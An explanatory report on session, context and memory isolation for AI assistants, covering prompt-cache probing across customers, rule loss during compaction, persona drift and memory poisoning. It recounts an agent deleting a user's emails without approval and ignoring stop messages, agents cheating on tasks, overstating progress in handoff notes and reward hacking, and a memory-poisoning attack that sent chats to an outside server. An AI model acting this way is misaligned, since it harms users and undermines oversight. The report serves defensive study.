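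If customers share a cache, one of them can use cache-hit probing to check whether another has sent a particular text. The faster response to a hit is a covert channel in Lampson's sense. Many providers also report how much of the input came from the cache and charge less for that part, which reveals the same information. In the merger example, one lawyer could learn that someone else had submitted a particular draft contract.

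In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They compared response times for new random prompts and for prompts whose opening an account had already sent. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers of at least one model. OpenAI shared the cache for a model that turns text into numbers for uses such as search, but kept its chat model's cache within each organisation. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, and some stopped sharing caches between organisations. The researchers could detect that someone had sent a known text, but they couldn't reconstruct an unknown one.

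The problem later reappeared at relays, companies that forward their customers' requests to model providers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. It found no cache sharing between accounts when requests went directly to the providers, but found sharing at all three when requests went through the relay OpenRouter. Groq reported cache hits across accounts in 100 per cent of the tests, and OpenAI in 4.8 per cent. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider, so the provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

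Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined five open-source programs for running a relay and found that none separated customers by default. They also studied 28 closed chat models from OpenRouter's rankings for one week in summer 2026. For 12 of the models, which accounted for 33.7 per cent of the group's traffic, one account could detect another's cached text. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, and the other 15 gave no clear result or were not tested. The leak therefore affects popular models, but the share of requests affected cannot be calculated from these figures, because the rankings give neither the share of traffic on each route nor the cache results of individual requests.

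Sun and colleagues also recovered hidden content on one relay route. They planted a sequence of eight words, each chosen from four known possibilities, in an account of their own and identified all eight from another account. They found no stable way to recover arbitrary text from a live service.

A relay can stop the leak only if each customer's identity reaches every cache that handles the request. In one test, an outer relay kept two customers separate, but an inner relay replaced their identities with its own and the leak returned. Lampson's transitivity rule covers this case, since confining the first program achieves little if the next one in the chain can leak.

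The providers' limits make this harder. Where Anthropic separates caches by workspace, it allows only 100 workspaces per organisation. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and customers can't create additional organisations themselves. A relay with thousands of customers must therefore put some of them in the same workspace or organisation unless they bring their own accounts. When Sun and colleagues attached a secret label for each customer to requests sent to OpenAI, cache hits across customers fell from three in three trials to none in three. However, OpenAI documents the field they used as a way to route requests and makes no security promise about it.

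### The price of separate caches

Gu and colleagues recommended a separate cache for each user. They expected this to keep much of the benefit of caching, since different users rarely send long prompts with the same opening. That argument is weaker for agents, because all users' prompts to the same coding assistant begin with the same thousands of tokens of standard instructions. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that up to 30 per cent of requests reuse an opening from a different user.

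Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of separating customers' caches by replaying 5,713 requests from real chats, placed after the standard instructions of five agents. Complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as a shared cache. They then shared only the standard instructions, which are public, and separated everything from the first private word onwards. This raised the cost by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent and exposed no private text across customers. The estimate covers only token costs, and the method protects private text only if the operator never labels it as public.

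Some researchers prefer to share the whole cache and hide which requests hit it. *Mirage* (2026), for example, disguises response times once the pattern of requests for a stored text looks like probing. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, identify a weakness in defences that disguise only the request that hits the cache. A hit frees the machine early, so every request waiting behind it also finishes sooner. On an otherwise idle machine, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. In a replay of real traffic, a single test detected cached texts of 256 tokens or more almost without error.

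Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit. Let ε measure how well an outsider can tell whether other customers' text was in the cache, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (with certainty), and let *k* be the number of other accounts that wrote the text. Then:

customer's gain from the shared text ≤ a constant × *k* × ε

If ε is zero, the customer gains nothing from the cache, though the provider can still save computation. The cache then satisfies noninterference, meaning that other customers' text changes nothing the customer can observe. This result formalizes Lampson's choice between closing a covert channel and limiting its capacity. The proof does not cover mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network, although the test also detected cached text on one of them. Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for groups that do not trust each other.

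### Choosing the boundary

Isolating each session protects best against carry-over. If a hostile passage in a contract misleads the assistant on Monday, a fully isolated session on Tuesday starts without that influence, even for the same lawyer. The same passage could mislead it again, because both sessions use the same weights. The lawyer also has to explain the merger again in each session.

Isolation by user carries a person's conversations and preferences from one session to the next and keeps everyone else from reaching them. This suits a personal assistant, but it doesn't protect the user from a bad instruction left over from an earlier session, and a lawyer with two clients would have both clients' papers inside the same boundary.

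Isolation by organisation is cheaper and lets colleagues share documents and cached instructions. Gu and colleagues see only a slight risk in caches shared within an organisation, because the organisation's owner controls who belongs to it. That reasoning fails for a relay, whose customers are strangers to one another. A company can create separate organisations for groups of employees who should not see each other's information.

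A boundary around each task would let several lawyers work on the merger over many sessions while keeping their other clients' papers out. It would also let the operator limit the assistant's credentials to what the merger requires. But a login identifies a person, not a task, so someone has to define each task, decide who belongs to it and close it when the work is done.

A product can use different boundaries for different layers. The contract assistant could run each session in its own microVM, store conversations by user, and restrict papers and credentials to one merger. It could use one shared cache for the software company's standard instructions and a separate cache for each law firm's other text. A lawyer barred from the merger might still learn from the firm's cache that a colleague had submitted a particular document. To prevent this, the firm would also have to separate its cache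 by task.

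## Resetting the context during long work

Keeping sessions apart does not help with problems that build up inside one session. As an agent works, its context fills with old requests, tool results and its own replies, which all influence its next step. The user or operator can let the context grow, trim it, or start a new one.

### Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat

In February 2023, Microsoft began frequently resetting conversations with the chatbot it had just added to its Bing search engine, after early users posted disturbing exchanges. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes one in which the bot declared its love for the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose and told him he was not happily married. In another, the bot insisted the year was 2022 and called the person who corrected it rude. Microsoft blamed very long sessions, of 15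 or more questions, for confusing the model and shifting its tone.

Microsoft's remedy, announced in *The new Bing & Edge*, was to cap chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the context. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) dates the change to 18 February. Microsoft expected little inconvenience because the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns.

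A week later, Microsoft raised the cap to six turns per session and 60 per day and promised to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. It later raised the cap to 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

The cap left less time for an argument to escalate. It could not correct the model's mistake about the year, since every new session used the same weights. Microsoft's announcement included figures on how people used the chat but not on how often replies went wrong, so it is hard to tell how much the resets helped.

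### Four ways to handle a long session

A five-turn limit would make most agents useless. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to rewrite its payroll program in another programming language. The job takes 400 steps, each with one call to the model and the action that follows. At the start, the company tells the agent not to touch the live payroll database without asking.

The simplest choice is to continue in the same context. The model keeps every word until the context window is full, but it has more to read at each step and may use that text less well. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide that Anthropic publishes for developers, describes "context rot", a decline in a model's ability to recall information from its context as the context grows. The model can therefore become less likely to follow the rule about the database while the rule is still in its context. OpenAI's *Safety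 and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. OpenAI trained a model specifically to remember them, and that model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures for either finding.

A lighter form of trimming, called clearing, replaces old tool results with short placeholders and keeps the record that the agent made each call. In He's example, an agent compares eight review articles of about 40,000 tokens each, and it could fetch any of them again after clearing. Anthropic's version starts at 100,000 tokens by default and keeps the three most recent results. It doesn't change the user's messages, so the payroll rule stays word for word. But if the rule came from a policy document that the agent opened, clearing could delete it. Developers can prevent this by exempting particular tools.

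Compaction goes further. Anthropic's version starts at 150,000 tokens by default and turns the whole conversation into a summary, including any earlier summaries.

The fourth choice is a reset with a handoff note, which the model writes in one session so that a fresh one can continue the work. The new session gets the fixed starting instructions, the note and access to the project's files. Everything else in the old context is gone, including failed attempts and misunderstandings, but also any unrecorded reasons for decisions.

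| Choice | What it keeps | What it loses | The rule about the payroll database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Everything, word for word | Nothing, though recall may weaken | Stays, but the model may overlook it |
| Delete old tool results | Messages, replies and the record of each tool call | The content of older results | Stays if a user's message contains it |
| Compact | A summary, and in some products the latest turns | Exact wording and whatever the summary omits | Stays only if the summary includes it |
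| Reset with a handoff note | The fixed instructions, the note and saved files | The rest of the conversation | Stays if the fixed instructions or the note include it |

Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* also covers rewinding a session to an earlier point and giving part of the work to a subagent, a separate agent with its own context. The material the subagent reads does not fill the main agent's context.

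Compaction and a reset can be very similar in practice. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied OpenCode in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent whose default compaction discards the entire history and puts the model's summary into a fresh context. A developer who plans a reset has more control over the text carried into the new context, because they can prescribe what the note must contain, check it against the files and choose a good moment to write it. Automatic compaction starts whenever the token count reaches a threshold.

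### Compaction and persona drift

Persona drift is a change in how a model presents itself during a session. A coding assistant asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat may reply that it has no preferences. After hours of debugging, the same model may answer "Python" and explain why.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compaction undoes this drift. The researchers copied the context of a real coding session at 12 points, asked each copy a few unrelated questions and then threw the copy away, so the questions never affected the session. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A lower score after the real session therefore reflects its content rather than its length.

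The main comparison covered 23 models but used only one session, of 9,643 steps. For 17 of the models, the two scores differed by at least 0.3 points. Over the session's first five compactions, drift in the four Anthropic models tracked rose about as often as it fell. Claude had produced the session, so models from other companies were continuing a transcript they had not written.

In a broader check of 57 sessions with 169 compactions in total, drift changed by an average of −0.03 points after a compaction. That is within the 0.08 points the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change. The result is good evidence that compaction does not reliably remove the drift, but the size of the drift is uncertain. The main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, while scores from a panel of five judge models differed even in direction. Newer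 models also varied widely, with a gap of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

The drift made Anthropic's models ignore an instruction to output a single command with no introduction more often, and it made several other models write much longer answers. Ding and colleagues did not find that drift made the agents' tool calls worse. They measured manner and stated preferences, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model's goals change during long work. They also cite earlier studies, including one by Laban and others, that found that models do worse on tasks spread over many turns.

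The timing of the drift matters more for planning resets than its average size. The drift was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Some models shifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps. Unrelated coding sessions produced a similar shift, which suggests that ordinary agent work causes it. If so, a full reset would help only until new work filled the context again.

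A reminder of about 78 tokens restored most models' scores to near the maximum without a reset. But on a separate test of output formats, a reminder that did not mention the persona worked just as well, so the benefit may come from interrupting the work with any short, clear instruction.

### When Anthropic's agents needed resets

In 2026, Anthropic described its work on agents that build whole applications over several hours. Its engineers found that models lost coherence as the context filled, and that some also showed "context anxiety", meaning they started wrapping up early as they approached what they took to be their limit.

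Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such a strong tendency to wrap up work early that compaction was not enough, because the tendency could persist when the agent carried on from a shortened history. Anthropic therefore had each session complete one feature and leave a structured handoff for a fresh agent, with the state of the work and the next steps. This solved the problem but made the software more complicated, used more tokens and added delays.

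The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped wrapping up its work early, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the building agent still worked coherently for more than two hours. Anthropic concludes that developers should retest such measures with each new model, because each measure rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone.

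Anthropic's account describes a few projects and contains no controlled comparison. Salle and colleagues ran controlled tests and found much the same for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference to these models' scores. But when the task was to reproduce research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 with late compaction and 0.38 with the earliest.

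These results concern the quality of the finished work. Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is saved on disk. An agent that loses track of its work can recover by rereading its files. A rule about how to behave often exists only in the conversation, and an agent that loses the rule may still get the same benchmark score.

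### How a summary drops a rule

The best-known case happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant running on a computer in her home. She asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. Fortune (2026) reports that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

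The agent began deleting emails in bulk from Yue's real inbox. She sent three messages over three minutes telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer. In the post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explains that the inbox's size triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction.

That explanation relies on Yue's own interpretation of events. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. The lost rule also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages.

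Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a different model and the same kind of compaction prompt. They told an agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for approval, let the context grow past 100,000 tokens, compacted it and then sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

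The rule was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries, and 28 of the 30 violations occurred in those sessions. Losing the rule therefore made a violation much more likely, but the agent still deleted nothing in most of the sessions without it. Some summaries also changed the task. One turned the request to suggest deletions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

Summaries are especially likely to leave out instructions about how to work and what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues used a second AI model to find 269 user instructions in 44 real coding sessions and check which ones remained after the next compaction. The summaries lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, 36 per cent of those about how to work, and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The payroll rule is of this last kind. The researchers suspect that the model writes down what it needs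 to continue the task, and it can continue without instructions about what it must not do.

The losses add up over repeated compactions. In another of their tests, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. The prompt explicitly asked the models to preserve constraints, but on average 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.7 from the thirtieth. Each summary draws on the one before it, so later summaries can't recover a lost rule. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

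Some agents in these tests also cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't have caused the cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even have caused the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to include that rule in the summary.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the missing rule causes the violation. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was in view, but after one compaction they broke it in 30 per cent of cases. Chen also checked whether each summary had kept the rule, this time including tests in which an attacker tried to get it removed. Violations occurred in 38 per cent of cases where the summary had dropped the rule and in none where it had kept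 it.

Chen then had some models act on summaries written by others. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, the violation rate stayed between 7 and 13 per cent whichever model acted on it. Summaries by DeepSeek or Claude led to rates between 33 and 93 per cent, even when GLM-5.1 was the agent. Switching to a cheaper model for summaries may therefore make a careful agent less safe.

Compaction affected arbitrary company rules most, raising violations of them by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of common safety norms, such as keeping secret keys private, by only 6. Models refuse many dangerous requests without instructions because training has put that tendency in the weights, but training can't supply a rule specific to one company, such as leaving its payroll database alone.

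A summary can omit a rule even when no attacker is involved. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss of safety instructions during compaction as one of the risks of routine operation.

### Putting the rules back after every summary

The simplest remedy is to keep the rules out of the summary's reach. The software stores them separately and copies them unchanged into the context after every compaction or reset. With *s* for the fixed starting text, *K* for the stored rules and *n* for the summary or handoff note, each fresh context is

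*C*₀ = *s* + *K* + *n*

The model writes only *n*, so if *n* leaves out the rule about the database, the next context still contains the rule because it is reinserted separately. Claude Code treats a project's main instruction file the same way. Chen found that reinserting the rule brought violations back to zero in the main tests and added about 47 tokens. Rules in the system message, which many products exclude from compaction, did not decay even without reinsertion.

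Users also add rules in the middle of a session, so the operator cannot store them in advance. Wang and colleagues built a tool in which a small model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing instruction to a list, which the software attaches to every later summary. The list retained more than 90 per cent of the instructions in each of three kinds of long session, while the ordinary compaction methods they tested kept 17 per cent on average. With the list attached, models gave the compliant answer to between 93 and 96 per cent of test questions. The operator also needs a way to remove rules that the user has withdrawn.

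A user without such a tool can make a summary slightly more likely to include a rule. Wang and colleagues found that marking the rule as important, repeating it or stating it shortly before the compaction helped, but none of this made retention reliable.

A model can also break a rule that is in its context. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction right after compaction cut unauthorised deletions from 30 sessions to 13. Chen's result of zero may not hold in such cases. The inbox agent had the same flawed summary in both conditions, and a summary that describes the task as deleting emails conflicts with a rule against deleting them. The software should therefore restore the user's original request along with the rules. For irreversible actions, permissions are safer than text, because an agent without permission to delete emails will not empty an inbox, whatever the summary contains.

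### A worked example with 400 steps

The payroll job shows how resets trade reading costs against the risk of losing a rule. Suppose each of the 400 steps adds 2,000 tokens to the context, and the model reads the whole context at every step. Without resets it reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 800,000 at the last. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 400) = 2,000 × 80,200 ≈ 160 million tokens

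Now suppose the operator resets the agent every 50 steps and passes on a note of 5,000 tokens. There are eight sessions with seven handoffs between them. The model reads the note at each of the 350 steps that follow the first handoff:

8 × 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) + 350 × 5,000 = 20.4 million + 1.75 million ≈ 22 million tokens

The context never exceeds 105,000 tokens, so the job also fits models with much smaller context windows.

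Cache discounts reduce the amount of money that resets save. At OpenAI's maximum discount of 95 per cent, the job would cost the same as 8.8 million full-price tokens without resets and 1.9 million with them.

Each handoff is also a chance to lose the rule about the database. If the rule survives each one with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it survives all seven with probability 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87. More frequent resets reduce the reading further but increase this risk:

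| Reset after every | Handoffs | Input tokens read | Chance that the rule survives them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 steps (no reset) | 0 | 160 million | 100% |
| 200 steps | 1 | 81 million | 98% |
| 100 steps | 3 | 42 million | 94% |
| 50 steps | 7 | 22 million | 87% |
| 10 steps | 39 | 6 million | 45% |

A real job has more than one rule. If there are ten, and each has the same 0.98 chance of being kept at each handoff, the chance that all ten remain after seven handoffs is about 24 per cent.

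The figure of 0.98 is also optimistic for automatic summaries. In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, 81 per cent of instructions survived one compaction. At that rate, an instruction would survive seven compactions in a row about 23 per cent of the time. A carefully designed handoff note might do better, but these studies tested only summaries.

If the software reinserts the rule, the rule's text survives every handoff. At Chen's 47 tokens, this would add about 16,000 tokens to the 22 million. The operator could then choose the interval between resets based on how well the agent works, without worrying that each reset might erase the rule.

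### Signs that a reset is due

The clearest sign that the context needs a reset is that the agent breaks a rule it followed earlier, or misstates the rule when asked. Asking in the session itself changes the context, so it is better to ask in a copy of the session, as Ding and colleagues did. Smaller lapses also count. For example, the agent may start adding introductions that the user told it to leave out, or declare the job finished while the task list still has open items.

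The number of compactions is a less reliable guide. In tests by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex did worse from about the eighth compaction, but GPT-5.4 showed no decline after 16 or more. An operator would have to find the limit for each model and kind of work.

A good time for a reset is the end of a self-contained piece of work, when the files are saved and the tests pass. The note for the new session can then be short, because most of the state is in the files. Restarting from the original instructions is also worthwhile before an irreversible step, such as switching the company to the new payroll program.

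### Signs that the note carries the drift forward

A reset does little good if the note passes on the problem the reset was meant to remove. The agent still has the drifted context when it writes the note, and its successor has no other record of the conversation.

A change in the wording of the task is one sign that the note passed to the next session is wrong. If the user asked for suggestions and the note describes a deletion job, the next session will start with the wrong task. Someone can catch this by comparing the note with the user's first message. Comparing each note with the one before it shows whether a prohibition has disappeared or "ask first" has turned into "ask if unsure".

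Agents can also overstate progress in their notes. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. In one of its tests, an agent built a music program with a record button that switched on and off but captured no sound. A separate agent assigned to check the work found the fault. If the builder had written a handoff note before that check, it could easily have listed recording as finished. A note is more trustworthy if it includes a test result for each claim, or if a separate agent checks it against the files.

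If a fresh session shows the same odd behaviour as the old one, the operator can start two more from the same saved files, one with the note and one with only the original instructions. If the behaviour returns only in the session with the note, the operator should discard the note and write a new one from the user's request and the files. If it returns in both sessions, the cause is probably in the files, the fixed instructions or the weights, and another reset will not remove it.

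## Controlling memory that is meant to last

A handoff note carries one job from one session to the next, but a memory store can hold an entry for months and bring it into sessions on unrelated subjects. Users want much of this carry-over, so the operator has to control which entries the system writes, reads and removes instead of wiping the store after every session.

### The life of a memory entry

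Suppose a bookkeeper uses one assistant for private errands and for work. While planning a holiday, she tells it to take the cheapest flight and skip the insurance. Her remark can go through six stages:

1. The assistant writes an entry, such as "Prefers the cheapest option and skips optional protection".
2. The store keeps the entry, perhaps with a date and a note of its source.
3. In a later session, software retrieves entries that seem relevant to the new request, often by comparing their meaning with it.
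4. The software inserts those entries into the context.
5. The assistant rewrites the entry, merges it with others or copies part of it into a new one.
6. The user, the assistant or an expiry rule deletes it.

This entry is misleading from the first stage because it leaves out the holiday. Rewriting can distort it further. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. After a few rewrites, the entry describes the user as loving very spicy food, and the assistant suggests ghost pepper wings.

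### What the main assistants remember and delete

Several of the main assistants remember things unless the user turns memory off. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, but off for Team and Enterprise plans until an owner turns it on. Claude saves topics during a conversation, so a changed deadline can reach the next chat at once. It leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion unless the user opts in. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists information that Claude doesn't store even if the user opts in, including government ID numbers and immigration status.

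Microsoft's Copilot also saves memories by default. Administrators of the business version can search and delete their users' memories, but they can't restrict what kind of information Copilot saves, and Microsoft's audit log does not record memory actions. In August 2025, Google let its Gemini app draw on past chats and turned the setting on by default (*Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*).

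ChatGPT can draw on the widest range of material. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources it can use when memory is on, which depend on the user's plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

A temporary chat creates no memories, but it may still use old ones. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, stated that temporary chats would not use memory. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, they can use it unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message. If the bookkeeper overlooks that option, her holiday preference can still influence a temporary chat about the company's accounts. Saving the chat afterwards turns it into a regular chat, which can add to memory.

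Companies also keep copies of these chats for a while. OpenAI may hold a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic keeps Claude's equivalent, incognito chats, for 30 days by default, according to *Use incognito chats*. Google saves Gemini conversations for up to 72 hours even if the user has turned activity storage off. In organisations that use Google's Vault archive for Gemini, the archive's retention rules also cover temporary and deleted chats, according to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*. These copies matter for privacy, but they can't change the assistant's behaviour unless a later session loads them.

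Deletion is harder to get right, because the same fact can sit in several places:

| Action | What it clears | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat in ChatGPT | The chat | A saved memory based on it |
| Delete a saved memory in ChatGPT | That entry | Mentions in past chats, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Choose "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT | Nothing | The original source, though ChatGPT should refer to it less |
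| Choose "Delete and turn off memory" in ChatGPT | The remembered information in the summary | Past chats |
| Delete a chat in Claude | The chat | Memory entries based on it |
| Pause memory in Claude | Nothing | The whole store, unused until the user resumes it |
| Reset memory in Claude | All memories, including those of projects | Past chats, which have a separate search setting |

A deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately, but OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company may take up to 30 days to remove it from its systems, with exceptions for security and legal duties. Deleted memories can also come back. If the bookkeeper turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from the chats still in her history. OpenAI therefore advises users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information,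 and to check files and connected apps.

### Harm without an attacker

The holiday entry is harmless until it affects an unrelated task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* using tool calls, the requests a model sends to make other software act. The model fills in each tool call's settings, which users rarely inspect one by one.

The researchers built 105 scenarios in seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each paired a work task with five or six memories about the user's private life. The biased memories reflected impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk or a preference for autonomy. In one scenario, the user skims novels quickly, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. Drift would appear as a "quick" check of the data where the job called for a "comprehensive"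 one.

For each scenario, the researchers first recorded the model's settings without any memories. They then counted how many of the task's critical settings moved from there to a worse value:

degradation rate = critical settings that got worse ÷ all critical settings

They repeated the test with neutral memories, which described private life in the same detail but expressed no such preference. Across eight models, the degradation rate was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. Most of the degradation therefore came from the bias, not from the mere presence of memories.

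These rates come from a worst-case test. A model generated the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. Most of the other models drifted more than GPT-5.2, so the effect isn't limited to the model the scenarios targeted. The wording of the memories mattered. When the researchers swapped in biased memories written for other scenarios, which shared no key terms with the task, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85 per cent of the effect but GPT-5.4 kept only 41 per cent. Dabas and colleagues did not measure how often real users' memories cause such errors.

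In the main test, the model's input showed that each preference came from private life. But three widely used memory frameworks often removed that information when storing the preference, turning an anecdote into a general directive. Degradation rates stayed well above the neutral rates.

Real tools have settings that can lead to the same mistake. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 tools that connect to models through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and flagged 10 per cent. They then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case, a memory about being relaxed about risk led the model to make a private code project public, though the code was subject to health-privacy law.

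The researchers also examined the internal activity of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The biased memories shifted this activity in the same direction as an instruction to be, for example, thrifty in every tool call. Shifting it back restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 drifted calls. This is good evidence that this model, at least, treated a private preference as a general instruction.

Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still well above the neutral rate of 0.07. A separate filter that passes on only relevant memories removed every biased one from the 105 scenarios, where private life and work had nothing in common. On 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, it kept 61 per cent of the relevant ones and let through 10.3 per cent of the irrelevant ones. For example, a user's admiration for the philosopher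 Peter Singer is relevant to planning a meal because it suggests the user is vegetarian, but the connection takes several steps to see. A filter strict enough to stop drift can therefore discard much of what the user wanted the assistant to remember.

### Agents that learn from their own record

Some agents also store records of their past attempts at tasks and consult them when they face a similar task. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested whether such a record can make an agent less safe. In the main test, the researchers wrote the record of past successes and failures themselves, gave it to the agent and then sent a new request. The models produced some unsafe responses, but only when they had this record. Results were similar when the record built up over time.

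They also found a form of reward hacking in which the agent copied whatever had accompanied high scores in the past. If the best-rated cases in a customer-service agent's record all ended in refunds, the agent might start giving refunds that nobody asked for. This can happen without anyone planting a false entry, because the agent can draw the wrong lesson from accurate records.

Clearing the record should help, because the same models without memory gave no unsafe responses in this test. But in the customer-service scenario, behaviour could worsen abruptly after a particular incident, so a monthly review might come weeks too late.

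### What a poisoned entry can do

Attackers can also cause these problems deliberately, through memory poisoning. In *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory* (2024), the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on ChatGPT's Mac app. A website that ChatGPT read for the user could make it save an attacker's instruction as a memory. The app then sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, including those from later conversations, to an outside server. OpenAI stopped the app from sending out text this way, but Rehberger noted that outside content could still cause ChatGPT to save memories.

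*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how stored content can become "silently authoritative". The assistant treats a passing remark, or a line from a stranger's document, as something it already knew. For example, the bookkeeper might receive an emailed invoice that gives a false bank account for a regular supplier. If the assistant saves the account number, it may use it weeks later, when the email is no longer in the context.

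In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the best available figures on how often memory poisoning succeeds. They tested three kinds of poisoning against agents on three sets of tasks. Entries that openly told the agent to misbehave succeeded in 22 to 47 per cent of cases, and forged records of past experience in 20 to 48 per cent. Dormant entries, which affect the agent only when a sensitive subject comes up, succeeded in 23 to 77 per cent.

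The agents also got less of their intended work done. On the tasks where dormant entries were most effective, the agents completed 11.5 per cent of the jobs, compared with 56 per cent once the researchers added their defence. All these tests began with poisoned entries already in the store, so they don't measure how easily an outsider could get one in.

### Who may write, and from what source

An operator can stop a bad entry before it is saved by letting the assistant read memory but not write to it while it handles material from strangers. ChatGPT's temporary chats already work this way if the user leaves personalisation on. Kasneci and Kasneci also list pausing memory updates as one response to a conversation that has become risky. The drawback is that the assistant also fails to save useful facts from that session, such as a supplier's real change of address.

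Lam and colleagues propose a check on every entry as part of their Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework. SSGM places separate software between the agent and its store. With *M* for the store, Δ for a proposed entry and *F* for a protected set of core facts, the rule for writing is

*M′* = *M* + Δ if Δ does not contradict *F*, otherwise *M′* = *M*

If the supplier's correct account number is among the core facts, the software rejects the false one, but it would also reject a real new account number. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a user who moves house. For a new supplier, there is no earlier number to contradict, so the software accepts the false one. SSGM is only a design, and Lam and colleagues report no experiments but set out hypotheses for others to test.

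SSGM also requires provenance, a record of where each entry came from, with a cryptographic signature to show that the record is genuine. In the invoice example, the assistant itself writes the entry, so a signature that identifies only the writer would make a stranger's claim look trustworthy. The signed record should identify the email attachment as the source of the account number, and so should the record for any later entry based on it.

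Even then, the record only helps if something acts on it. A model may read "source: email attachment" and make the payment anyway. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that models should propose actions and separate software should authorise them. For example, the payment system could refuse any account number the company hasn't confirmed, regardless of what is in the assistant's memory.

### Separate stores for separate parts of life

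Partitioning limits where a stored entry can be used. ChatGPT offers project-only memory, which lets chats in a project refer to one another but not to anything outside it. Claude gives each project its own memory. If the bookkeeper handles payments in such a project, a holiday remark she made outside it can't affect them.

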